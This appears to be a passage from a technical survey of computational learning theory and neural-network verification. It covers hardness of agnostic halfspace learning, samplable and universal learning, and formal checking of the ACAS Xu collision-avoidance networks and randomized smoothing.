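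Feldman and colleagues first show that when some set of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations in a linear system, it is NP-hard to find a set that satisfies even 1 per cent. An equation that requires some quantity to be zero can then be replaced with two inequalities, one requiring the quantity to be above −s and the other requiring it to be below s, for some small s. Values that satisfy the equation satisfy both inequalities, but values that miss it by more than s satisfy only one. Values that miss almost every equation by more than s therefore satisfy little more than half of the inequalities.

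*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that the task remains NP-hard even when a simpler rule, a single AND-formula, is right on 99 per cent of the examples. If all the labels were correct, the deleting algorithm would learn that formula almost at once.

These theorems apply only to learners that output a halfspace. An improper learner, which can output another kind of rule, might do better. In 2006, Feldman and colleagues could rule out improper learners only under a cryptographic assumption, and only when nearly half the labels were wrong.

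### Telling real labels from coin tosses

A newer method also covers improper learners. It relies on the fact that no learner can predict new random labels better than chance. *On Learning versus Refutation* (Vadhan, 2017) gives a simple version. Suppose a learner trained on m labelled examples predicts the label of a new one correctly at least two-thirds of the time, whatever the distribution. Someone has a data set of 10m examples and wants to know whether a rule in the class produced the labels or whether they are random. They train the learner on m examples drawn from the data set, then draw one more and have the learner predict its label.

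If a rule produced the labels, the learner is right with probability at least 2/3. If the labels are coin tosses, the learner has no information about the answer unless it has already seen that example, which happens with probability at most 1/10, so it is right with probability at most 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.6. Repeating the test on more data separates the two cases. The form of the hypothesis makes no difference. Returning a table of the examples, which defeated the colouring reduction, does not help here because the learner has seen at most a tenth of the data. Vadhan also proves a converse, that an efficient way to recognize random labels yields an efficient learner.

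A class is therefore hard to learn if its labels are hard to tell from random ones. To show this for halfspaces, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) starts from XOR constraints. Each constraint picks K of n unknown bits and specifies whether the number of 1s among them must be odd or even. If some assignment of the bits satisfies every constraint, simple algebra finds it. If the best assignment satisfies only 99 per cent, the known efficient algorithms need on the order of n^(K/2) constraints to tell the system from a random one, where every assignment satisfies about half. Daniely assumes that telling the two apart is hard for some much smaller number of constraints.

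In simplified form, the reduction goes as follows:

1. Treat each constraint as an input. An assignment of the bits then acts as a rule, which labels a constraint yes if the assignment satisfies it.
2. So far every label is yes. Toss a coin for each constraint, and on heads swap "odd" for "even" (or the reverse) and change the label to no. If the constraints were random, the labels are now coin tosses. If some assignment satisfied 99 per cent of them, its rule still agrees with 99 per cent of the labels.
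3. Turn the XOR rule into a halfspace, at the cost of up to another 1 per cent of errors.
4. Run the learner. If its hypothesis does noticeably better than guessing on the data, report that the constraints have structure. Otherwise, report that they are random.

The third step is possible because an XOR depends only on how many of its K bits are 1. With K = 10,000 random bits, that number lies between 4,800 and 5,200 more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A polynomial of degree 400 can match the alternating odd-even pattern on those 401 values. If the input also lists the products of up to 400 of its entries, the polynomial is a weighted sum, so comparing it with a threshold gives a halfspace. (The reduction first checks that no small group of bits appears suspiciously often, because the argument needs the constraints to look random in this respect.)

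Daniely concludes that, under the XOR assumption, no efficient learner can guarantee an error noticeably below 50 per cent, even if some halfspace errs on only 1 per cent of inputs, or on any smaller fixed fraction. The best efficient algorithm Daniely cites beats guessing only when OPT is at most about (log n)/n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of features, n, grows.

### An assumption that failed

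Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) introduced the method in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*. They point out that it requires less than cryptography does, because a cipher has to defeat every attacker, while the proof can choose its constraints after the learner is fixed and only has to defeat that learner. But the number of constraints must exceed the number of examples the learner can read, and a polynomial-time learner may read n^10 or n^100 examples. The constraints must therefore stay hard to refute (to recognize as impossible to satisfy) however large a power of n their number is.

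Daniely and colleagues assumed this was true of a broad family of constraint types, provided each constraint involved enough variables. From this assumption, which they called strong, they derived that halfspaces with noise, DNF formulas with any growing number of terms, and intersections of any growing number of halfspaces are hard to learn.

Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015) refuted the assumption less than two years later, in *How to refute a random CSP*. For halfspaces, the 2013 paper had used majority constraints, which require most of the chosen bits to be 1. Allen and colleagues found an algorithm that examines these bits four at a time. Given about n² random constraints, it can certify that under every assignment, the bits in each group of four positions are distributed almost like four coin tosses. If each majority constraint has 25 or more variables, no assignment can then satisfy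 nearly all of them. About n² constraints are therefore enough for refutation, however many variables each one has.

This attack doesn't work on XOR constraints. The three-bit strings with an odd number of 1s are 001, 010, 100 and 111. In any two positions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 appear equally often, so two bits at a time look random. In general, any set of fewer than K bits in a K-bit XOR constraint looks random, which is why Daniely could use XOR constraints to recover the halfspace result. A weaker form of the result for DNF formulas was also recovered, under an assumption about random satisfiability problems. It now requires the number of terms to grow faster than log n.

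The original theorem, that learning is hard if the assumption holds, is still correct, but it stopped being evidence that learning is hard once the assumption failed. Supporters of the assumption had reasons to believe it, including a proof that one large family of algorithms would take exponential time, but the successful attack came from outside that family. The evidence for XOR is better in this respect. Allen and colleagues show that their own attack belongs to a powerful family called sum-of-squares algorithms, and earlier work had proved that these fail on XOR with noticeably fewer than n^(K/2) constraints. A method outside the family could still succeed. The satisfiability algorithm of October 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because it runs far slower than polynomial time.

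### Friendlier inputs and milder noise

The hardness results let an adversary choose both the inputs and the wrong labels. Restricting either one can make efficient learning possible again.

Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2005), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed. For any fixed ε, their algorithm then runs in time polynomial in n and achieves an error within ε of the best halfspace's, whatever the labels. It fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels and predicts yes where the polynomial exceeds a threshold. This works because a low-degree polynomial can closely approximate any halfspace on average over such inputs. The algorithm also works for Gaussian inputs, whose features are independent draws from a bell curve.

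The required degree rises as ε falls, so high accuracy takes a lot of computation. Daniely cites a result by Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari that suggests this is unavoidable. If a standard problem about noisy XORs is hard, no algorithm for Gaussian inputs can run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

Massart noise allows any distribution of inputs but restricts the errors in the labels. A halfspace determines the correct labels, and each label is wrong with a probability that depends on the input and never exceeds a limit η below one half. The correct label is therefore always the more likely one, whereas an adversary who can change 1 per cent of labels could reverse every label in a region containing 1 per cent of inputs. Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos found the first efficient algorithm for this setting, according to an abstract on the website of the podcast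 Talking Machines. Its error is at most η + ε.

An error guarantee of about η can be far above the optimum. Suppose one input in a hundred has a 30 per cent chance of being mislabelled, and the rest are always labelled correctly. The best halfspace disagrees with only 0.3 per cent of the labels, but η is 30 per cent, so the algorithm only guarantees an error of at most about 30 per cent.

| Labels | Inputs | Guarantee for an efficient learner |
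|---|---|---|
| All correct | Any distribution | Error at most ε |
| Each wrong with the same probability, below one half | Any distribution | Within ε of the best halfspace |
| Massart noise, at most η at each input | Any distribution | Error at most η + ε |
| Any | Uniform or Gaussian | Within ε of the best halfspace, for fixed ε |
| Any, though some halfspace fits 99 per cent | Any distribution | Nothing noticeably better than guessing, if the XOR assumption holds |

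### Checking the inputs before relying on them

A designer who uses an algorithm for Gaussian inputs needs some reason to think that the inputs are Gaussian. Checking this fully is infeasible when there are many features. In 2022 Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed testable learning, in which the algorithm may either output a hypothesis or reject the data. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

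- Whatever the distribution, if the algorithm accepts, its hypothesis has error at most OPT + ε.
- If the inputs really are Gaussian, the algorithm accepts.

A typical test averages each feature, its square, and products of a few features, then compares these averages with the values expected for a Gaussian. If they match closely enough, low-degree polynomials can approximate halfspaces on the actual data, which is all the learning algorithm needs.

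Acceptance doesn't show that the inputs are Gaussian. A feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same average, average square and average cube as a standard Gaussian (0, 1 and 0). Its average fourth power is 1 instead of 3, so a test that stops at cubes would miss the difference. The guarantee still holds, because it depends only on the quantities in the test. But it covers only average error on the distribution that supplied the data. A kind of input that occurs once in a million hardly changes the averages, so the data can pass while the hypothesis fails on every such input. Acceptance also doesn't show that OPT is small. If the test rejects the data, the learner might still have succeeded on it.

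*Testable Testing* (2026) applies a similar idea to property testing, where an algorithm decides whether an unknown rule has a certain form or is far from every rule that does. A tester for AND-formulas that has to work under every distribution needs at least on the order of n^(1/3) queries. The paper's testers, which are built around the assumption that inputs are uniform, need only a constant number.

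### Faster algorithms for noisy ORs and ANDs

Even a single OR or AND is difficult to learn without any assumption about inputs or noise. Barrett-Wilt, in *UW–Madison Team Honored with Best Student Paper Award at Premier Machine Learning Conference*, gives the example of a hospital that might admit patients who have symptom A or symptom B. For two decades, the fastest known algorithm for learning such rules from noisy labels took time 2^Õ(n^(1/2)), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. In April 2025, Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced this to 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) for ORs. At about the same time, Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025) reached the same running time for ANDs in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*. The two problems are equivalent because reversing the answer to "A or B" gives "not A and not B".

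The older algorithm fits a polynomial of degree about √n. Diakonikolas and colleagues observe that a degree of about √r is enough for inputs with at most r true facts. They deal separately with the "heavy" inputs, which have more:

1. If the best OR says yes to nearly all heavy inputs, answer yes on those and fit a polynomial to the rest.
2. Otherwise, guess a heavy input to which the best OR says no. None of the facts that are true of this input can belong to the OR, so delete them all and start again with at least r fewer facts.

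The second step can happen at most n/r times. Some of the guesses will be wrong, so the algorithm repeats the whole procedure enough times that at least one run probably gets every guess right. Setting r to n^(2/3) balances n/r against √r, making both equal to n^(1/3).

With 1,000 facts, r is 100 and the degree falls from about 32 to about 10. Ignoring constants in the exponent, fitting the polynomial then takes roughly 10^30 steps instead of 10^95, which is still far too many to run. Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that accepting an error of α × OPT instead of OPT multiplies the exponent by α^(−2/3). A hospital that could tolerate eight times the lowest possible error rate would cut the exponent to a quarter.

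A much faster algorithm may exist. The lower bounds that Chen and colleagues cite grow only like n raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), and they apply only to algorithms that use the data through statistical averages. But a large improvement would also speed up learning DNF formulas, for which the best known running time has been 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) since 2004. This is because, for a DNF formula with s terms, some single AND always predicts the labels slightly better than guessing, and boosting can combine many such weak predictions into an accurate one.

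The new learners are already useful as components of other algorithms. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (2026) studies a class whose rules divide n facts into n^(1/3) blocks. Its algorithm runs the noisy-AND learner on each block and boosts the results, which lowers the exponent to about n^(2/9).

### Labels that people supply

Systems in medicine and transport often learn from labels that people have assigned, some of them wrongly. The harm these errors do depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. If a pharmacist occasionally ticks the wrong box, the errors are close to random noise, which an efficient learner can handle. But a pharmacist who misunderstands one drug mislabels every prescription for it. Either kind of error could make 1 per cent of the labels wrong, but the second violates Massart's condition, because the wrong label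 is the more likely one on prescriptions for that drug.

Collecting more labels from the same pharmacist wouldn't help, since a learner that fits them perfectly will reproduce the misunderstanding. If three people labelled every case and each erred independently on 1 per cent of them, the majority label would be wrong on only about 0.03 per cent. But if all three had learned the same mistake in training, the majority label would repeat it, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

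An agnostic guarantee also measures error against the labels, not the truth. Suppose 1 per cent of the labels are wrong and the true rule is a halfspace. A learner that meets the guarantee disagrees with at most 1 per cent + ε of the labels, so it may be wrong on as many as 2 per cent + ε of inputs. Test data labelled by the same people has the same faults, so a rule that reproduced their mistakes exactly would score 100 per cent, higher than the 99 per cent for a rule that was always right. Developers of a system that must fail less than once in a million cases would need a more reliable source of labels, such as a record of what later happened to each patient, at least for the cases where a mistake would be most dangerous.

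## Problems that are hard only on data nobody can generate

Noisy halfspaces are learnable when the inputs are Gaussian, but few real data sets are Gaussian. *Samplability makes learning easier* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) studies the much weaker assumption that some efficient process can produce the data.

The PAC definition requires a learner to succeed on every distribution, even one where drawing a single input would take longer than the age of the universe. Blanc and colleagues consider this too strict, because the learner must be efficient while the distribution, its adversary, may take unlimited computing power to sample from. If each example takes that long to produce, learning will be slow however fast the learner is. They quote the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo, who doubted that real life would "solve intractable problems just to give us a hard time".

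### Sets that generators mostly miss

In samplable PAC learning, a generator is a circuit that turns random bits into an input, and its size s is the number of gates. The learner must succeed for every target rule in the class and every distribution that a generator of size s can produce. The learner's running time and number of examples may grow polynomially with s. The guarantee is still worst-case, but over a smaller set of distributions.

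To show that this restriction matters, Blanc and colleagues look for a large set H of inputs that efficient generators almost never produce. No set can avoid every generator, because a generator can store one member of H and output it every time. A generator of size s can store about s/n inputs of n bits each. The definition therefore allows k exceptions. A set H is evasive if, for every generator of size s, there are k inputs whose removal from H leaves a set that the generator produces with total probability below ε.

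They prove that such sets exist by choosing H at random:

1. Put each of the 2^n possible inputs into H with a small probability q, independently.
2. Take any one distribution, and set aside the inputs that have probability 1/k or more. There are at most k of these.
3. The remaining members of H have an expected total probability of at most q. Since each contributes less than 1/k, a standard inequality shows that the total reaches ε with probability at most e^(−εk/6), provided ε is at least 2q.
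4. The number of circuits of size s is limited. If k is on the order of (s log s)/ε, the failure probabilities for all of them add up to less than 1, so some H evades every generator at once.

The concept class contains a rule for every possible labelling of H, and every rule outputs "no" outside H. The class shatters H, so its VC dimension is the size of H. With n = 100 and q = 2^−50, H has about 10^15 members. The lower bound of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues implies that a learner that must succeed under every distribution needs at least about 3.5 × 10^15 examples for an average error of 1 per cent.

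If the data are samplable, the memorizing learner that worked on the satisfiability class works here too. It errs only on unseen members of H. All but k of these have total probability below ε. An input with probability p is missing from m examples with probability (1 − p)^m, so it adds at most p × e^(−pm) to the expected error. This is largest when p = 1/m, where it equals 1/(2.718m). Therefore

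expected error ≤ ε + k/(2.718m)

For ε = 0.5 per cent and generators of up to about 400 gates, counting the circuits shows that k = 10 million is enough. The expected error then falls to 1 per cent with about 736 million examples, nearly five million times fewer than before.

The learner achieves this without finding any pattern in H, because unseen members of H rarely appear. If the label "yes" means danger, the learner raises the alarm only for dangers that appeared in its training data.

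### Proofs and conjectures

Blanc and colleagues prove this gap in the number of examples without any unproven assumption. But most of the rules in their class are too complicated for any feasible computer to evaluate. This is unavoidable, because classes of small circuits have a small VC dimension, so learning them never takes exponentially many examples. For rules that small circuits can evaluate, the gap has to be in computing time. Proving that gap requires some assumption, because all such classes are efficiently learnable if RP = NP.

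For their result on small circuits, Blanc and colleagues assume that one-way functions exist, which is standard, and that some evasive set is both explicit and large, which is a new conjecture. A set is explicit if a small circuit can check whether an input belongs to it, and large if it has more than polynomially many members. They label the set's members with pseudorandom functions. No efficient learner can predict these labels if the data are spread evenly over the set, but memorizing still works on any samplable distribution.

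Cryptocurrency mining uses a similar contrast between checking and finding. Anyone can check that a string's hash, a scrambled summary of it, begins with fifty zeros, but finding such a string takes about 2^50 attempts. Blanc and colleagues prove that their conjecture holds in an idealized world where every program can consult the same enormous table of random bits. Real programs have no such table, so this result is evidence for the conjecture but not a proof. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient generator could draw almost evenly from any explicit set.

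A modest increase in the generator's size can provably remove the benefit, again without assumptions. For every s, there is a class that needs polynomially many examples under generators of size s, but exponentially many under generators larger by a factor of about n log s. With n = 100 and s = 1,000, that factor is roughly 1,000, ignoring constants. Anyone who relies on the data coming from a simple process therefore needs a justified limit on how complex that process can be.

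### Why long terms are easy to ignore

DNF formulas, which are ORs of AND-terms, are an older and more natural example. The best known distribution-free learner takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) when the number of terms is polynomial in n. Servedio reports that a 1990 algorithm by Karsten Verbeurgt needs only n^O(log(n/ε)), which is quasi-polynomial, if the inputs are uniformly distributed. With n = 1,000 facts, 1,000 terms and an error ε of 1 per cent, setting the unknown constants to one gives about 10^50 steps under uniform inputs and about 10^299 without that assumption, so neither program could finish.

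The uniform case is easier because each extra condition halves the share of inputs that satisfy a term. A term with 17 conditions is true of one input in 131,072. If all 1,000 terms were at least this long, they would together be true of less than 0.8 per cent of inputs. A learner can therefore ignore every long term and search for a formula made of short ones.

Under other distributions, a long term can be true of half the inputs. Real prescriptions are far from uniform. Transplant patients, for example, often take the same combination of drugs, so twenty facts that would coincide once in a million uniform inputs might coincide in one prescription in a hundred. A small sample may not reveal that the inputs aren't uniform. *A Distributional-Lifting Theorem for PAC Learning* (2025) points out that uniform inputs look the same as inputs from a hidden subset until an input repeats, which typically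 takes about a million samples if the subset has a trillion members.

Ignoring long terms can be dangerous even when the inputs are uniform. A long term describes an unusual combination of circumstances, such as a drug interaction that harms only patients with several conditions at once. A learner could omit every such term and still satisfy its guarantee.

Nobody has proved that the gap for DNF formulas is real, and a faster distribution-free algorithm may exist. A gap has been proved for monotone rules, where making a fact true never changes the answer from yes to no. Servedio describes a polynomial-time algorithm by Michael Kearns, Ming Li and Valiant that predicts any monotone rule slightly better than guessing on uniform inputs. No distribution-free learner can do this without exponentially many examples. This is because a monotone rule can assign any labels to the inputs with exactly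 half their facts true, since making more facts true never turns one of these inputs into another. There are 184,756 such inputs with twenty facts and about 10^17 with sixty.

### Fixing the distribution before the sample grows

Another objection to distribution-free analysis is that it lets the worst distribution change with the sample size. In the two-input example of Blumer and colleagues, the critical input b has a probability just above ε. If a designer collects more data to reach a smaller ε, the worst case becomes a new distribution in which b is rarer. In practice, the distribution usually stays the same as the sample grows.

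Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, therefore fix the distribution first. They cite experiments by David Cohn and Gerald Tesauro in which the error could fall much faster than PAC theory predicts. In their definition, a class is universally learnable at rate R if some learner has the following property. For every distribution consistent with a rule in the class, there are positive constants C and c such that, for every sample size m,

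expected error after m examples ≤ C × R(cm)

A PAC guarantee would need the same constants for every distribution. Here, each distribution may have its own. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, every class has one of three best possible rates:

- Exponential, or e^(−m). Every finite class has this rate, and so do thresholds on whole numbers.
- Linear, or 1/m. Thresholds on a continuous scale, such as "dose above t", have this rate.
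- Arbitrarily slow. The error tends to zero, but however slow a rate someone names in advance, some distribution is at least that slow infinitely often. The class of all rules on a continuous scale is an example.

The rate is exponential unless one can keep asking yes/no questions about the labels of inputs forever, choosing each question based on the earlier answers, with some rule in the class always fitting the answers so far, whatever they are. For thresholds on a continuous scale, one can always ask about the midpoint of the remaining range. For thresholds on whole numbers, an answer such as "at or below 100" leaves only finitely many possibilities, so the questions eventually run out. A similar test, which uses growing groups of inputs instead of single ones, separates linear rates from arbitrarily slow ones.

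Some classes have an exponential rate although they are not PAC learnable. Suppose the inputs come in separate blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the class contains every rule whose positive inputs all lie in one block. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a single positive example identifies the block, which leaves only finitely many rules.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to imperfect labels, measuring error relative to the best rule in the class. This error can fall at four possible rates. For finite classes the rate is exponential, and for infinite classes it is almost exponential, slightly faster than 1/√m, or arbitrarily slow.

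### A rate without a stopping point

The exponential rate for finite classes follows from the finite-class bound, with ε replaced by r, the smallest positive average error of any rule in the class H under the given distribution. After m examples, the probability that any rule with positive error still fits them all is at most |H|e^(−rm). If no such rule fits, the learner's rule has zero average error, so it is right on every input that has any chance of occurring. A PAC guarantee with a fixed ε does not ensure this.

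The designer chooses ε, but r depends on the unknown distribution. For AND-formulas over the pharmacy's twenty facts, a 99 per cent chance of a perfect rule requires:

| Smallest positive error, r | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,658 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 266,000 |
| 1 in a million | 26.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 26.6 billion |

A developer can't tell from the data which row applies. Suppose the program is wrong only on a kind of prescription that occurs once in a billion. After 266,000 examples, it will almost certainly have a perfect record in training and testing, just as it would if that kind never occurred. A safety case needs a sample size at which the developer may stop, and the exponential rate doesn't give one. Bousquet and colleagues note that researchers studying learners that choose which examples to have labelled had earlier called this kind of quantity "unverifiable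 sample complexity".

An algorithm with the best universal rate may have a weaker worst-case guarantee than other algorithms. In *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026) study how to predict numbers using a list of M candidate predictors and m examples. Picking the predictor with the smallest error on the sample gives an exponential universal rate, but its worst-case excess error is on the order of √(ln M/m). Methods that combine several predictors can achieve (ln M)/m. With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 examples, these are about 0.026 and 0.0007, ignoring constants. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that one combining method, Q-aggregation, gives both guarantees for finite lists. For infinite lists, they prove that improving one guarantee can weaken the other.

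### Which distributions should count?

A minimax guarantee covers the worst distribution in some set. A Bayesian instead averages over the possible distributions, weighting each by a probability called its prior.

The two approaches can give very different answers about the pharmacy's rare prescriptions for children. Let q be the share of prescriptions that are for a child and meet all the pharmacist's conditions. If none appear among the m examples, the program misses them all, so they add q(1 − q)^m to the expected error. With 2,658 examples, this added error is largest when q is one in 2,659, where it is about 1.4 in 10,000. A Bayesian who considers every q from 0 to 1 equally likely gets 1.4 in 10 million. One who considers every order of magnitude from one in a billion up to 1 equally likely gets 1.8 in 100,000. Either prior could be taken to express no opinion about q, but their results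 differ by a factor of more than 100.

A Bayesian can object that the minimax calculation assumes a peculiar world where doubling the sample halves the share of children. The pharmacy probably knows roughly how many children it serves, and ignoring this could delay a useful system while the developer collects unnecessary data. A defender of minimax can reply that the prior matters most for rare cases, which have too little data to correct it. A company seeking approval also has a reason to choose a favourable prior that a regulator may not share. The minimax reply seems stronger for a system that has to meet a strict failure limit, unless independent evidence supports the prior. The two sides could still agree on a limited set of distributions and require a guarantee for all of them, as samplable PAC does.

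| Guarantee | Distribution of inputs | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| PAC | Worst case over all distributions | Yes |
| Samplable PAC | Worst case over generators of size s | Yes, given s |
| Uniform-distribution | One named distribution | Yes |
| Universal rate | Any distribution, fixed before the sample grows | No |
| Bayesian | Average over a prior | Yes, given the prior |

Goldberg and colleagues, who call the distribution-free model "overly pessimistic", also prefer samplable inputs, which an efficient algorithm can generate. Averaging over target rules as well would not make every class learnable, because learning to decrypt RSA seems to stay hard even when the key is random.

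### What an efficient adversary can still do

Many of the hard distributions in learning theory are easy to generate. The one on which learners of monotone rules fail can be generated by randomly shuffling equal numbers of trues and falses. The colouring proof uses so few inputs that a generator can store them in a list, and Eve generates her own RSA examples. These results therefore still hold if we assume that the data are samplable.

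Under this assumption, error is also still averaged over inputs, so a learner may get a rare, dangerous input wrong every time. These mistakes add up as the system is used.

Samplability also doesn't exclude attackers, because anything an attacker can efficiently produce is samplable by definition. Blanc and colleagues extend their results to online learning, where an adversary presents the inputs one at a time. They show that the number of mistakes a learner must make can depend on the adversary's computing power.

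The PAC guarantee no longer applies if an attacker changes the distribution after training. Suppose H is a set like the strings whose hash begins with fifty zeros, and the memorizing learner has finished training. An attacker making a billion attempts a second can find a new member of H in about 13 days. They can then submit that input repeatedly, and the learner will answer no every time, even if the correct answer is yes.

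## A collision-avoidance network checked on every input

For some small neural networks, a computer can prove that the network is right on every input in a region, so an attacker who searches that region for rare failures will find none. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

ACAS Xu began as a table listing advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried replacing it with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes altogether. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Its five inputs are the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, called the intruder, and the speeds of both aircraft.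 Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even a perfect record in those would only put the failure rate below about two in a million, averaged over encounters of the simulated kind. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, instead wrote down ten properties and had a program check each one for every input in a stated region:

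| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 hours |
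| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 hours |
| Four properties that each require one particular piece of advice | 1 each | Proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

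In the last case, the program found an input on which the network's advice differed from the original table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 violations in the second row acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

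Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units in six layers. A unit calculates a weighted sum of the values it receives. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and passes the sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on zero. Once a solver fixes which units are active, the network is a linear function of its inputs, and linear programming can find the worst input in a region.

A network with two units, like one that Katz and colleagues use as an example, is small enough to check by hand. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the output y is the sum of what they pass on. Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and y must never exceed 1. Taken separately, each unit can pass on as much as 1, so a quick estimate shows only that y is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem into cases:

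| First unit | Second unit | Inputs in this case | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x above 0 | x |
| Inactive | Active | x below 0 | −x |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 only | 0 |
| Active | Active | None | – |

The output is at most 1 in every case, so the property holds for all infinitely many inputs. The solver doesn't need to examine all four cases, because once it assumes x is positive, −x is negative and the second unit must be inactive.

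The same method finds violations. If y must never fall below 0.001, the solver quickly finds that x = 0 breaks the rule. Only one input in a thousand breaks it, so a thousand random tests would miss every violation about 37 per cent of the time.

A third unit could be active or inactive in each of the four cases, which makes eight, and every further unit can double the number. With 300 units there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. Many are impossible, as one was here, but some networks do need an exponential number of cases. If every unit depends on its own input, all the combinations occur. A network with only one input can also need exponentially many cases if it has many layers. The two-unit network folds the line from −1 to 1 in half, so its graph has two straight pieces. Subtracting 1/2 from the output and feeding the result into another such pair folds the line again and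 gives four pieces, and a third pair can give eight.

Reluplex tries to avoid splitting by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to allow a unit's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input. The program repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits on a unit only after five repairs have failed to resolve the inconsistency. It also keeps narrowing the range of values that each unit can take. Once it had split on about a tenth of the units, this narrowing often determined the state of all the others. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved each in 93 seconds or less, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

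### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a region violates a property of this kind. (A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP.) The problem is in NP because anyone can check a violation by running the network on it. To show that it is NP-hard, they convert satisfiability problems into networks. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single unit can then evaluate the clause "a OR b OR NOT c" by calculating

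1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

For each clause, the network computes a value that equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. A few extra units keep every input close to 0 or 1. The network adds up the clause values, and the solver has to decide whether the total can equal the number of clauses. A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every satisfiability problem.

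This is a worst-case result over networks and properties, so it gives no reason to think that a network trained to avoid collisions resembles one that encodes a hard formula. It also describes how difficulty grows with network size and sets no minimum time for checking a network of 300 units.

### Larger networks and faulty proofs

Since 2020 an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared programs that verify networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions in that year's set, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The tools proved that the property held in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47. Reluplex needed about ten days for the 166 questions it settled in 2017, though on older hardware. Three tools also solved all 100 random satisfiability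 problems, with up to 100 variables, that had been encoded as networks, so even networks built to be hard to verify can be manageable at that size.

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 questions about it. Some of these allowed changes to one pixel of an image, and others to every pixel. The same tool settled only 125 of 200 questions about two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, in which every pixel value could change by 1/255. These classifiers were vision transformers, whose units perform more complicated operations. The α,β-CROWN team had also removed the easy questions from this set when proposing it. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the kind of unit and the size of the region.

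*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN again in first place. Large language models can have thousands of times as many parameters as VGGNet-16, which was still among the test networks.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 false properties, with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches were unlikely to find them. One tool reported 12 of the properties as proved, and another reported 18.

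Reluplex also rounds its arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee its answers. Different computers can round differently, so an input very close to a boundary may violate a property on one machine but not on another. Earlier competitions allowed for this by relaxing the property slightly. Ladner and colleagues note that one tool could then prove the original property while another found a violation of the relaxed one, and the judges could accept both answers. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the original conditions exactly to count against another tool's proof.

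### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works with much larger networks, because it only needs to run the network. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the network gives the same answer with probability p, where p is above one half. No change to the image smaller than

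σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If σ is 0.5 and p is 99 per cent, the safe distance is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The explanation starts with the set of all noisy images that receive the common answer. Moving the original image shifts the noise with it, which may lower the probability of this set. Among all sets with probability p, the one that loses most is a halfspace whose boundary is perpendicular to the move. Its probability falls to one half when the image has moved σ × Φ⁻¹(p), so no other set can fall to one half after a shorter move.

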